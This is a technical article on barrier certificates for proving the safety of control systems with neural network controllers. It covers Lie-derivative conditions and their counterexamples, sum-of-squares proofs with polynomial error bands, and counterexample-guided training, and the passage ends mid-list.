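# Learned barrier certificates: proving the safety of systems with neural networks in the loop

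## Inductive invariants and barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a dynamical system safe. Here, a dynamical system is anything whose state (positions, speeds, temperatures) changes over time by a known rule, such as a car, a drone, a chemical plant, or a computer model of one. The system is safe if no trajectory from an initial state, where the system may start, reaches an unsafe state, such as one in which a car touches a wall. A barrier certificate gives every state a number, which is at most 0 at every state the system can reach and above 0 at every unsafe state. The states with the number 0 form the barrier.

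Barrier certificates entered safety verification in 2004, when Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* applied a tool from the validation of nonlinear models to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Interest has grown since engineers began to train neural networks as controllers. A neural controller maps the measured state to a control input, such as a steering angle or a motor voltage. Even very good test results do not show that it will never fail. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that address this problem by also learning a certificate, often as a second neural network.

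Simulation and reachability analysis are other ways to argue for safety. Simulation covers only the trajectories that are run, and the number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*). Reachability analysis computes a set that encloses every state the system can reach, typically by advancing the initial set one short time step after another. Because few differential equations have closed-form solutions, the enclosure is usually larger than the true reachable set, and the excess tends to grow over time. A barrier certificate requires neither computation, because its conditions involve only the function and the rule of motion. A valid certificate covers all future time. However, somebody has to find the function, and a failed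 search doesn't establish whether the system is safe or unsafe.

### From program loops to closed loops

The logic comes from computer science. Suppose a variable x starts at 0 and each pass of a program loop adds 2. We can prove that x never equals 7 by using the statement "x is even", because it holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and it excludes 7. The statement "x is not 7" is too weak to prove the same way. It allows x to be 5, which a pass would turn into 7, and so it doesn't rule out 5 even though that value never occurs.

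An inductive invariant is a set of states, like the even numbers, that contains all initial states and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave. A safety property is usually true of all reachable states without being inductive, so the standard technique is to look for an inductive invariant that implies the property (Kong, He and colleagues, 2013, *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*). Control theory has long had a similar notion, the positively invariant set, which no solution that starts inside it can later leave. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) connects the two notions.

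A physical system in discrete time can take the place of the program. It follows x' = f(x, u), where x is the current state, u is the control input and x' is the next state. A neural controller π sets u = π(x), which gives the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)), with no free input. This is also a loop in the programming sense, with one pass per time step.

The controller is a feed-forward network. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to each entry. The most common activation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which makes the network continuous and piecewise linear. Smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid make the network differentiable everywhere.

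A toy system has the update x' = 1.5x + 0.5u, initial states between -1 and 1, and unsafe states at distance 2 or more from 0. With no control, a start at 1 leads to 1.5 and then to 2.25, which is unsafe. A network with two ReLU units can compute the controller π(x) = 2·max(0, -x) - 2·max(0, x), which equals -2x, so the closed loop is x' = 0.5x. The function B(x) = x² - 1 is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 3 on the unsafe ones. If x² is at most 1, then (0.5x)² is at most 0.25, so a state with B at most 0 always leads to another such state.

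In general, a barrier certificate for a discrete-time closed loop is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

The safety proof is by induction. B is at most 0 at step 0, and if it is at most 0 at step t, it is at most 0 at step t + 1. So B is at most 0 at every step, and the system never reaches an unsafe state, where B would be positive, however long it runs. The set of states where B is at most 0 is an inductive invariant, and B is a way to represent it. With a real controller of hundreds or thousands of units, the hard part is checking the step condition for infinitely many states at once.

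The converse also holds, so a discrete-time system is safe exactly when a certificate exists (*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, 2026). If a system is safe, the function B that equals -1 on every reachable state and 1 elsewhere is a certificate. This function is useless in practice, because writing it down requires the reachable set, which the method was meant to avoid computing. A safe system may still lack a certificate of a convenient form, such as a polynomial of degree 4 or a network small enough to check.

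### The condition in continuous time

Most physical models are differential equations, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018) draws the analogy between such equations and program loops, but a differential equation has no next state on which to test B. The replacement is the Lie derivative, the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. It is the gradient of B times the vector field:

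Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) = Σᵢ (∂B/∂xᵢ) · fᵢ(x, π(x)).

With the same controller u = -2x, the system ẋ = x + u becomes ẋ = -x, and the Lie derivative of B = x² - 1 is 2x · (-x) = -2x². This formula requires B to have a gradient. If B is a network of ReLU units, it has no gradient at its kinks, but smooth activations give it one everywhere.

A discrete step can jump over the barrier from anywhere inside, so the step condition has to hold at every state with B(x) ≤ 0. A continuous trajectory can only get out by passing through B(x) = 0, so checking only those states seems enough. The safest version is the strict condition, which requires Ḃ(x) < 0 at every state with B(x) = 0.

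Suppose a trajectory starts at an initial state at time 0 and is at an unsafe state at time T. Then B(x(0)) ≤ 0 and B(x(T)) > 0. Let s be the last time before T at which B is at most 0. B changes continuously along the trajectory, so B(x(s)) = 0 and B is positive after s until T. Its rate of change at s therefore cannot be negative, so Ḃ(x(s)) ≥ 0. This contradicts the strict condition, so no such trajectory exists for any T.

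Prajna and Jadbabaie state the theorem only for trajectories that stay inside X, the chosen region of the state space on which the conditions hold. The proof does not cover a trajectory that leaves X and comes back.

### Why "at most 0 where B = 0" is not enough

Many papers state the condition with the weaker inequality Ḃ(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0. This is wrong, although it looks harmless because a trajectory that runs along the barrier does not cross it.

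Take the one-dimensional system ẋ = 1 with initial set [-2, -1], unsafe set [1, 2], and B(x) = x³. B lies between -8 and -1 on the initial set and between 1 and 8 on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, the only state where B = 0, so it is at most 0 there as required. All three conditions hold, yet the trajectory from -1, x(t) = t - 1, passes 0 at time 1 and reaches the unsafe state 1 at time 2.

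Along this trajectory B equals (t - 1)³, which levels off for an instant at the barrier and then keeps rising. The safety proof above fails at this point. It shows that the rate of change at the crossing is at least 0, and the weak condition requires it to be at most 0, so a rate of exactly 0 satisfies both and there is no contradiction. The problem comes from the choice of function, not from the set it describes. The function B(x) = x has the same zero level and the same signs, but its Lie derivative is 1 at the barrier, so it fails even the weak condition.

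### Three repairs

The strict condition is the simplest repair. It rejects x³ because at x = 0 it would require 0 < 0. It also works for any continuous vector field, even one whose solutions are not unique. However, it also rejects some valid certificates. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives the example ẋ = x with initial states x ≥ 0 and unsafe states x ≤ -1. The system is safe because a state at or above 0 never goes below it, and B(x) = -x captures this exactly. But the barrier is at x = 0, which is an equilibrium, so the Lie derivative there is 0 and the strict condition fails.

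Kong and colleagues instead require Ḃ(x) ≤ λB(x) at every state of X, for some constant λ fixed in advance. This suffices because the derivative of e^(-λt) · B(x(t)) is e^(-λt) · (Ḃ - λB), which is never positive, so B(x(t)) ≤ e^(λt) · B(x(0)) ≤ 0 for all t ≥ 0. For the counterexample, the condition is 3x² ≤ λx³, or 3 ≤ λx when x is nonzero. For any λ, this fails at all nonzero x close enough to 0.

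The sign of λ matters in practice. With λ = 0, B may not increase anywhere in X, a condition Prajna and Jadbabaie already offered alongside their main theorem. With λ < 0, B may rise towards 0 inside the invariant set, but the permitted rate shrinks as B approaches 0. Kong and colleagues recommend negative values because the resulting sets can fit more tightly around the reachable states. However, where B is positive, a negative λ forces B to fall at a minimum rate, even at states the system never visits. A negative λ is therefore a good default, but it does not always work. For ẋ = -x and B = x² - 1, λ = -2 works everywhere, but λ = -3 fails where x² exceeds 3. In the example ẋ = x with B = -x, only λ = 1 works on the whole line.

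Safety depends on the condition only at the barrier, B = 0, but imposing it everywhere can make a certificate easier to compute. For a fixed λ, any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, so the certificates form a convex set that convex optimisation can search. A condition imposed only on B = 0 lacks this property, because the points where it applies change with B. Convexity helps when B is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so training is non-convex either way, which is probably why many neural methods check the condition only at the barrier.

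Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, generalise the right-hand side further, to Ḃ ≤ ψ(B). Here ψ is an analytic function of one variable such that the equation θ̇ = ψ(θ), started at or below 0, never goes above 0. The choices ψ = 0 and ψ(θ) = λθ recover the earlier conditions. Their example shows what the extra freedom buys. The system is

ẋ₁ = x₁² - 2x₁ + x₂,  ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂² - 2x₂,

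with initial states within 0.1 of the origin and unsafe states at distance 0.5 or more. The function B = x₁² + x₂² - 0.04 is a certificate with ψ(θ) = -θ + 2θ². No polynomial of degree 2 or less satisfies the condition Ḃ ≤ λB on the whole plane, because cubic terms in the Lie derivative win far from the origin. The trouble lies entirely far away. On the barrier itself, a circle of radius 0.2, the Lie derivative of this same B is at most -0.064, so the strict condition holds with room to spare.

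The remaining repair keeps the weak inequality, Ḃ ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, and also requires ∇B to be nonzero there. This excludes the x³ counterexample, whose gradient at 0 is 3 · 0² = 0. Ghorbal and Sogokon derive this version from a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. They also state that if solutions are unique and ∇B is nonzero on the barrier, trajectories stay in the set B ≤ 0 if and only if Ḃ ≤ 0 on the barrier.

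Because the gradient is nonzero on the barrier, we can prove that trajectories stay in the set by adding a small inward push to the system. When X is the whole space, we replace f with f - ε∇B, where ε is a small positive number. On the barrier the Lie derivative becomes Ḃ - ε|∇B|², which is below 0. The pushed system therefore satisfies the strict condition and never leaves the set. As ε shrinks to 0, the pushed trajectories approach the true one, which also stays in the set because a limit of states with B at most 0 has B at most 0. If the gradient vanishes at a point on the barrier, the push is zero there and the strict condition fails.

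The assumption that solutions are unique is necessary here. In the variable y = x³, the counterexample becomes ẏ = 3y^(2/3) with B = y. The gradient is now 1 everywhere and Ḃ is 0 on the barrier, but y(t) = (t - 1)³ still crosses it. The vector field is so steep near 0 that several solutions pass through that point. Local Lipschitz continuity, a bound on how fast f can change between nearby states, prevents this. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units are locally Lipschitz, so the closed loop is too if the physical model is.

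| Condition on Ḃ | Where it must hold | B = x³ for ẋ = 1 (unsafe system) | B = -x for ẋ = x (safe system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ḃ ≤ 0 | where B = 0 | holds | holds |
| Ḃ < 0 | where B = 0 | fails | fails |
| Ḃ ≤ λB | everywhere in X | fails for every λ | holds for λ = 1 only |
| Ḃ ≤ 0 and ∇B ≠ 0 | where B = 0 | fails | holds |

### Sound and complete

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, which is a function proposed as a barrier certificate. It is sound if it never accepts an invalid certificate, and complete if it always accepts a valid one. A verifier that tests the weak condition is unsound even if its arithmetic is perfect, as the x³ column shows. A verifier that tests the strict condition can be sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects -x for ẋ = x. Soundness is essential for safety because accepting an invalid certificate gives a false proof, whereas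 rejecting a valid one only wastes a search.

Papers differ in which condition they use. Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem uses the weak form, and the proof asserts without justification that B cannot become positive under it. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, uses the strict inequality. *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) still gives the weak form as the non-convex alternative to requiring Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere. Ghorbal and Sogokon note that Taly and Tiwari's *Deductive Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) had already explored the problems that vanishing gradients cause.

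*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) states the weak form of the condition and checks it with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The solver searches for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0. For B = x³ and ẋ = 1, it would correctly report that no such state exists. The paper's networks can represent this B exactly, because their polynomial activations allow some hidden units to cube their input. Training does push Ḃ below 0 in a band around the barrier, so the networks found may well satisfy the strict condition. The solver's result doesn't prove that they do, but it would if the search were for Ḃ ≥ 0 instead of Ḃ > 0.

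Kranzlmüller and colleagues state the strict condition, and their training loss reaches 0 only when a guaranteed upper bound on Ḃ along the barrier is below 0 by a small margin. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) and *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) also use the strict condition, with the term "strict barrier certificate".

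Completeness has a second meaning when a program searches for B as well as checking it. Peruffo and colleagues claim that their loop of training and checking is sound, but not that it is complete, because it may run forever without producing a certificate. A timeout therefore does not show whether the system is safe.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate applies to a single closed loop. Retraining the controller changes f(x, π(x)), so the proof no longer holds. A control barrier function shows that at each relevant state at least one allowed input keeps the system safe, without fixing a particular controller. In Dawson and colleagues' form, each state must have an allowed input u with Ḃ(x, u) ≤ -α(B(x)), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(B) = γB with γ > 0, which gives Kong and colleagues' condition with λ = -γ.

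Whether such a function exists depends on the limits on the input. For ẋ = x + u and B = x² - 1, the Lie derivative at x = 1 is 2(1 + u), so safety at that point requires u ≤ -1. A motor that can deliver any u between -2 and 2 can meet this condition. If the motor can deliver only values between -0.5 and 0.5, every allowed input pushes the state past x = 1, so B is not a control barrier function.

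Given a valid function, an engineer can keep an untrusted neural controller and filter its output. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed input that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the one the network proposes. If u enters the system linearly, the inequality is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program. Much of this literature uses the opposite sign, with a function h that is at least 0 on the safe side. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also does this for ordinary barrier certificates. Setting B = -h converts between the two conventions.

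## Sum-of-squares proofs with a polynomial in place of the neural controller

If B and the dynamics are polynomials, sum-of-squares (SOS) programming can prove a barrier condition for infinitely many states with a finite calculation. It rewrites a polynomial as a sum of squares, which is never negative. A neural controller is usually not a polynomial, so SOS methods replace it with a polynomial and account for the difference.

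### Squares and semidefinite programs

Let r(x) = x⁴ - x² + 1, and let z be the column vector of the monomials 1, x and x². We look for a symmetric matrix Q with zᵀQz = r(x). Matching coefficients leaves one free parameter, a, and the rows of Q are (1, 0, a), (0, -1 - 2a, 0) and (a, 0, 1).

A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if yᵀQy ≥ 0 for every vector y. Such a matrix factors as LᵀL, so zᵀQz equals |Lz|², a sum of squares. Here Q is positive semidefinite exactly when -1 ≤ a ≤ -0.5. Setting a = -1 gives r(x) = (1 - x²)² + x², which proves r is never negative. Setting a = 0 gives the same polynomial, but Q then has a negative diagonal entry, so it is not positive semidefinite and does not yield a proof.

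In general, a computer searches for Q. The coefficient equations are linear in the entries of Q, and the positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, so the search is a convex problem called a semidefinite program. If the polynomial has unknown coefficients that enter linearly, such as those of B, the solver can find them at the same time. The test is incomplete because some non-negative polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ - 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares.

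### Multipliers and the bilinear problem

Each barrier condition needs to hold only on a certain set, and multipliers express this restriction. To show that q(x) ≥ 0 wherever g(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find a sum-of-squares multiplier σ(x) for which q - σg is also a sum of squares. Then q ≥ σg everywhere, so q is non-negative wherever g is, but may be negative elsewhere.

Suppose polynomials g, h and k are non-negative exactly on the initial set, the region X and the unsafe set, respectively. Then B is a barrier certificate if these three expressions are sums of squares for some small δ > 0:

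- -B - σ₁g
- B - σ₂k - δ
- -Ḃ + λB - σ₃h - δ

The multipliers σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ must be sums of squares. The multiplier λ can be any polynomial because it applies to the equation B = 0. Where that equation holds, the term λB vanishes and leaves the strict condition Ḃ ≤ -δ. The last expression also generalises Kong and colleagues' condition Ḃ ≤ λB by replacing the constant λ with a polynomial λ(x).

The product λB makes the problem difficult. When B and λ are both unknown, their coefficients multiply each other, so the problem is bilinear. Bilinear constraints are not convex. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (-1, -1) both satisfy bλ ≥ 1, but their midpoint (0, 0) does not. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, note that deciding whether a bilinear problem of this kind has a solution is NP-hard. One can run a local solver,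 but it may miss solutions. Fixing λ in advance makes the problem convex, but may exclude every valid B. Fixing B also makes it convex, but then the solver only checks that one candidate.

Even the convex problems grow quickly. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to C(n + d, d) coefficients, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For a polynomial of degree 2d, the vector z has length C(n + d, d). The last two columns below are for a Lie derivative of degree 6, which arises when B has degree 4 and the vector field has degree 3.

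| State variables | Coefficients of B, degree 2 | Coefficients of B, degree 4 | Length of z | Distinct entries of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 84 | 3,570 |
| 12 | 91 | 1,820 | 455 | 103,740 |

The multipliers need their own matrices. Higher-degree multipliers can prove more, but the degree needed to guarantee success can be exponential in the number of variables, so in practice users set a much lower limit.

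### A polynomial with an error band

SOS methods generally need the dynamics, control inputs and barrier functions to be polynomial, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. A tanh controller makes Ḃ non-polynomial, so it has no polynomial coefficients to match. A ReLU controller is a different polynomial on each of its linear pieces, and a large network can have very many pieces.

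The proof replaces π(x) with p(x) + w, where p is a polynomial and w is an unknown error with |w| ≤ ε. If |π(x) - p(x)| ≤ ε at every state in X, then π(x) always equals p(x) + w for some allowed w, so a certificate that works for every allowed w also works for the real closed loop. In the SOS program, w is an extra variable with the constraint ε² - w² ≥ 0.

Take the system ẋ = x + u with the one-unit controller u = -2 tanh x on the interval X = [-1, 1]. The initial states are those with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 0.95. The first two terms of the Taylor series of tanh give the polynomial p(x) = -2(x - x³/3). The error of p grows with |x| and is just under 0.19 at the ends of X, so ε = 0.19 is a valid bound.

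The candidate B = x² - 0.81 has the right signs on the initial and unsafe states and is zero at x = ±0.9. At x = 0.9, p is -1.314, so the Lie derivative is 1.8(0.9 - 1.314 + w). Its largest value is 1.8(-0.414 + 0.19), or about -0.40. The same holds at x = -0.9 by symmetry, so B satisfies the strict condition.

An SOS program would prove this without visiting the two barrier points separately. With λ(x) = (4/3)x² - 0.72, the fourth-degree terms cancel and

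-Ḃ + λB = 0.2x² - 2xw + 0.5832 = 5(w - 0.2x)² + 5(0.19² - w²) + 0.4027.

The first term on the right is a square, and the second is non-negative for every allowed w. Where B = 0, the equation therefore gives Ḃ ≤ -0.4027. In many dimensions, the barrier is a curved surface instead of two points, but an identity of this kind still bounds Ḃ at every point on it.

If ε is above 0.414, an error w of 0.414 or slightly more makes the Lie derivative at x = 0.9 non-negative, so the proof fails. Moving the barrier to x = ±0.707 raises the tolerable error slightly, to 0.471. Beyond that no certificate exists, because a constant error of that size would carry the state from 0.5 to 0.95. The real system is safe, with a Lie derivative of about -0.96 at x = 0.9, but the polynomial approximation is too inaccurate to prove it.

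Unlike a certificate for a single controller, this proof covers every controller inside the band, so an engineer can retrain the network and keep the certificate if the new network also stays within ε of p.

### Finding the polynomial and proving its error

A Taylor model is a polynomial with an interval that encloses its error. A program can compute one for a whole network by passing polynomials and intervals through it layer by layer. According to *POLAR* (2021), a tool for reachability analysis, standard Taylor models cannot handle non-differentiable activations such as the ReLU, and their error intervals grow rapidly as they pass through the layers. *POLAR* combines Taylor models with Bernstein polynomials, which need no derivatives.

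A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted combination of the network's outputs on a regular grid. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, use this method with a known error bound. If the state space is rescaled to a box with sides of length 1, and the polynomial has degree dⱼ in variable j, the error is at most

(L/2) · √(1/d₁ + ... + 1/dₙ).

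Here L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output changes per unit change in the input. The bound works for any Lipschitz network, including one with ReLU units, but it is very loose. In the tanh example, L is 4 after rescaling, so the bound is 2/√d. Guaranteeing an error of 0.19 takes degree 111, although the Taylor polynomial achieves it with degree 3. The bound is loose because it uses only L. A standard bound based on the second derivative guarantees the same error for a Bernstein polynomial of degree 5.

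The situation is worse in high dimensions. If we replaced the network with a constant, its output at the centre of the box, the Lipschitz bound on the error would be L√n/2. A Bernstein polynomial of degree d in each variable reduces this bound only by a factor of √d, but requires evaluating the network at (d + 1)ⁿ grid points.

Regression usually gives a much better polynomial than a Taylor expansion. On the interval from -1 to 1, the cubic -1.95x + 0.434x³ stays within 0.01 of -2 tanh x, whereas the Taylor cubic is off by up to 0.19. However, a small error at the fitted points does not guarantee a small error between them. One can bound the error everywhere by measuring it on a grid and using Lipschitz constants to limit how much it can grow between grid points. Here the slopes of the network and the cubic are at most 2 and 1.95 in magnitude, so 22 equal cells suffice to certify an error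 of at most 0.19. With the same spacing and constants, a six-dimensional state space would need 22⁶ cells, or more than 100 million.

For ReLU networks, a mixed-integer program can replace the grid. It uses a binary variable for whether each unit is on or off and finds the largest difference between the network and the approximation. If the solver handles only linear expressions, linear pieces must replace the polynomial, and their error must be added to ε. The resulting error bound can be tight, but the worst-case running time is exponential in the number of ReLU units. The lecture *Functional Overapproximation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* lists polynomial regression as an approach for ReLU networks and Bernstein approximation for continuous networks in general.

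Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, reverse the order of the steps. They fit p by least squares to network outputs along simulated trajectories, search for a B that permits the widest possible error band, and then check whether the network stays inside that band. The approximation therefore needs to be only accurate enough for the safety proof. Their controllers have random weights, and the check identifies sets of weights that are safe. On nonlinear systems with up to seven state variables, the safe sets contained as much as 95% of the probability.

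### Verifying a given controller

In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations* (2021), Sha, Chen and colleagues find certificates for an existing neural controller by approximating it with a polynomial whose error is bounded. They compute candidates from the approximated system, then use SMT solvers to identify which are real barrier certificates. They report an advantage over the previous state of the art on a set of benchmarks.

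A semidefinite solver works with rounded numbers, so its output satisfies the SOS equations only approximately. Separating the final check from the search lets an SMT solver such as Z3 check a polynomial candidate exactly. However, this check can become the bottleneck. Vertovec and colleagues list Sha and colleagues' method among the SMT-based approaches that scale poorly with network size.

### Training the controller and proving it safe

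Yang and colleagues train their own controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases with the distance from the unsafe set. Their verifier then replaces the trained network with a Bernstein polynomial and an error band, and uses PENBMI, a local solver for bilinear problems, to find a B of fixed degree. It searches for the largest set with the same shape as the required initial set from which it can prove safety. The procedure stops if this set contains the required initial set.

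Otherwise, the program changes the coefficients of B as little as possible so that B separates the whole initial set from the unsafe set. The Lie derivative of the changed B may have the wrong sign on the barrier, so B is not yet a certificate. It guides the next round of training, in which the network loses reward whenever the state is near the barrier and not moving towards the safe side.

The paper works through a version of the Van der Pol oscillator,

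ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = -x₁ + x₁³/3 - x₂ + u,

with both variables between -3 and 3. The initial set is a disc of radius about 1.1 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (-1, -1). With the first controller, the verifier could certify only a disc of radius 0.90. After retraining, the new controller, a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 20 units, had a certificate for radius 1.10, which covered the initial set.

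In this example, Yang and colleagues approximate the first controller by a cubic with ε = 0.05, but the method described does not give an error bound that small. The cubic is about 2.81 at the corner (-3, 3) and -0.07 at (3, 3). If it is accurate to within 0.05, the network's output changes by at least 2.77 between these corners. They are at distance 1 in the rescaled box, so L must be at least 2.77. The Bernstein bound for degree 3 in each variable is then at least 1.13, more than 20 times the stated error. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would require a degree above 1,500 in each variable.

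The difference matters for the proof because the first certificate tolerates an error of only about 0.11 at the barrier point (0, -0.594), so it passes there with ε = 0.05 and fails with ε = 1.13. The true error may well be below 0.05, but the theorem the paper relies on does not prove it. Yang and colleagues call their procedure sound, which is correct if ε is a proven bound.

They tested the complete procedure on 12 systems with two to nine state variables and compared it with nncontroller, the tool from *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, which trains a controller network and a certificate network together. The times below include training, and the controllers are those of Yang and colleagues.

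| State variables | Hidden layers × units in each | Degree of B | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, nncontroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 20 | 2 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 56 s | 32 s |
| 4 | 5 × 30 | 4 | 41 s | 185 s |
| 5 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 423 s | 2,217 s |
| 6 | 5 × 30 | 4 | 943 s | none in 10,000 s |
| 7 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 1,829 s | none in 10,000 s |
| 9 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 6,209 s | none in 10,000 s |

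Yang and colleagues' method solved all 12 problems, with at most three rounds of training each, while nncontroller solved eight. On those eight, their method took 92 seconds on average and nncontroller took about 320, but a single five-dimensional system accounts for most of the difference. Nncontroller was faster on all five systems with two or three variables. Yang and colleagues also solved a 12-dimensional quadcopter model, which took 54,314 seconds, or about 15 hours.

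These results are good evidence that the polynomial approach can reach higher dimensions than a joint search for two networks, but weaker evidence about large controllers. Every system in the table with three or more variables has a controller of the same size, so the rise from 56 to 6,209 seconds comes from differences between the systems, not controller size. The paper also gives no ε for the benchmark systems, so it is unclear how much of the method's tolerance the approximations used.

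### Later versions and the remaining limits

Recent work has mostly changed how programs find the barrier certificate B. In *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024) train a network to propose a candidate for B, then verify the candidate with SOS. Because B is fixed before verification, only the convex check remains. Ren and Zhao get the same benefit from candidates that a language model proposes.

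The closest successor to Yang and colleagues' method is NBCRL, a tool that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*. It trains a controller, encloses it in a polynomial with an error band, and then looks for a neural certificate using SOS. If it finds only an invalid certificate, it uses that certificate as a penalty in further training. The largest system has 12 dimensions, as in 2021.

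*Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems* (2024) avoids the need for a guaranteed ε in a different way. It computes a polynomial substitute for the trained network, with an error bound that holds only with high probability, and then proves safety for the polynomial controller. The proof applies directly if an engineer installs the polynomial itself, regardless of the error. If the engineer installs the network instead, the safety guarantee depends on the error bound and so holds only with high probability.

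Controller complexity affects both the size of ε and the size of the SOS program. A quick way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. For a tanh network with five hidden layers and six matrices, each of norm 2, this gives 64, even if the network's output is almost flat. The Bernstein bound grows in proportion to this estimate. A tighter Lipschitz estimate helps, but a controller whose output changes sharply still needs a high-degree polynomial, which makes the SOS program larger.

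Approximating kinks takes a particularly high degree. On the interval from -1 to 1, the best polynomial of degree d differs from a single ReLU, max(0, x), by up to about 0.14/d, so halving the error requires doubling the degree. For tanh, the error falls much faster as d grows. Raising the degree of p also raises the degree of Ḃ. With 12 state variables, one error variable and a quadratic B, the vector z needs up to 105 monomials if the vector field has degree 3, and up to 8,568 if it has degree 9.

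There are two partial remedies. If u enters the dynamics linearly, so does w, and proving the condition at w = ε and w = -ε is enough. This removes the extra variable, but a controller with m outputs has 2ᵐ combinations to check. One can also divide the state space into regions and approximate the network separately in each, as *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) does for systems with random disturbances. This reduces the error in each region, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the dimension.

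Another option is to describe the network with polynomial constraints instead of approximating it. The output y of a ReLU with input v is the only value that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y - v) = 0. These constraints are exact, so no ε is needed. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) and *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) use constraints of this kind to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at an equilibrium. The same constraints could go into a barrier program, but each unit adds a variable. A controller with five layers of 30 ReLU units would add 150 variables to a 12-dimensional system, and a vector of all monomials up to degree 2 would have 13,366 entries instead of 91.

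## Training a neural barrier from counterexamples

A program can train a network to serve as B using sampled states, rather than solve for B's coefficients, and then use a solver to check whether the network satisfies the barrier conditions everywhere. If it doesn't, the solver returns a state that violates a condition, and the program adds that state to the training data and trains again. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) traces it to a 2006 paper on program synthesis. Peruffo and colleagues used it in 2020 to train neural barrier certificates.

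Take the system ẋ = -x on the interval from -3 to 3, with initial states between -1 and 1 and unsafe states where |x| ≥ 2. Suppose the random sample contains unsafe states only on the right. Then B(x) = x - 1.5 fits every sample. B is at most -0.5 on the initial states and positive on the sampled unsafe states, and Ḃ is -1.5 at the barrier, x = 1.5. The solver rejects this candidate and returns the counterexample x = -2, an unsafe state where B is -3.5.

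No straight line is positive at both -2 and 2 and at most 0 between -1 and 1, so the next candidate must be nonlinear. B(x) = x² - 2 is at most -1 on the initial states and at least 2 on the unsafe ones, and Ḃ is -4 where B(x) = 0. The solver finds no violation, which proves that B is a valid barrier certificate, and the loop stops.

### The network and its loss

Peruffo and colleagues mostly use polynomial activations. In a hidden layer, one group of units passes its input unchanged, the next squares it, the next cubes it, and so on up to a chosen order γ. The whole network is therefore a polynomial, which a solver can handle. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, so two cubic layers give degree 9. To keep the degree low in deeper networks, the method alternates polynomial layers with linear ones.

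Training minimises a loss with one term for each barrier condition. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (2020), use the simplest version. With a small margin τ ≥ 0, which can differ between conditions, a sampled state s adds

- max(0, B(s) + τ) if s is an initial state,
- max(0, τ - B(s)) if s is unsafe,
- max(0, Ḃ(s) + τ) if |B(s)| ≤ β.

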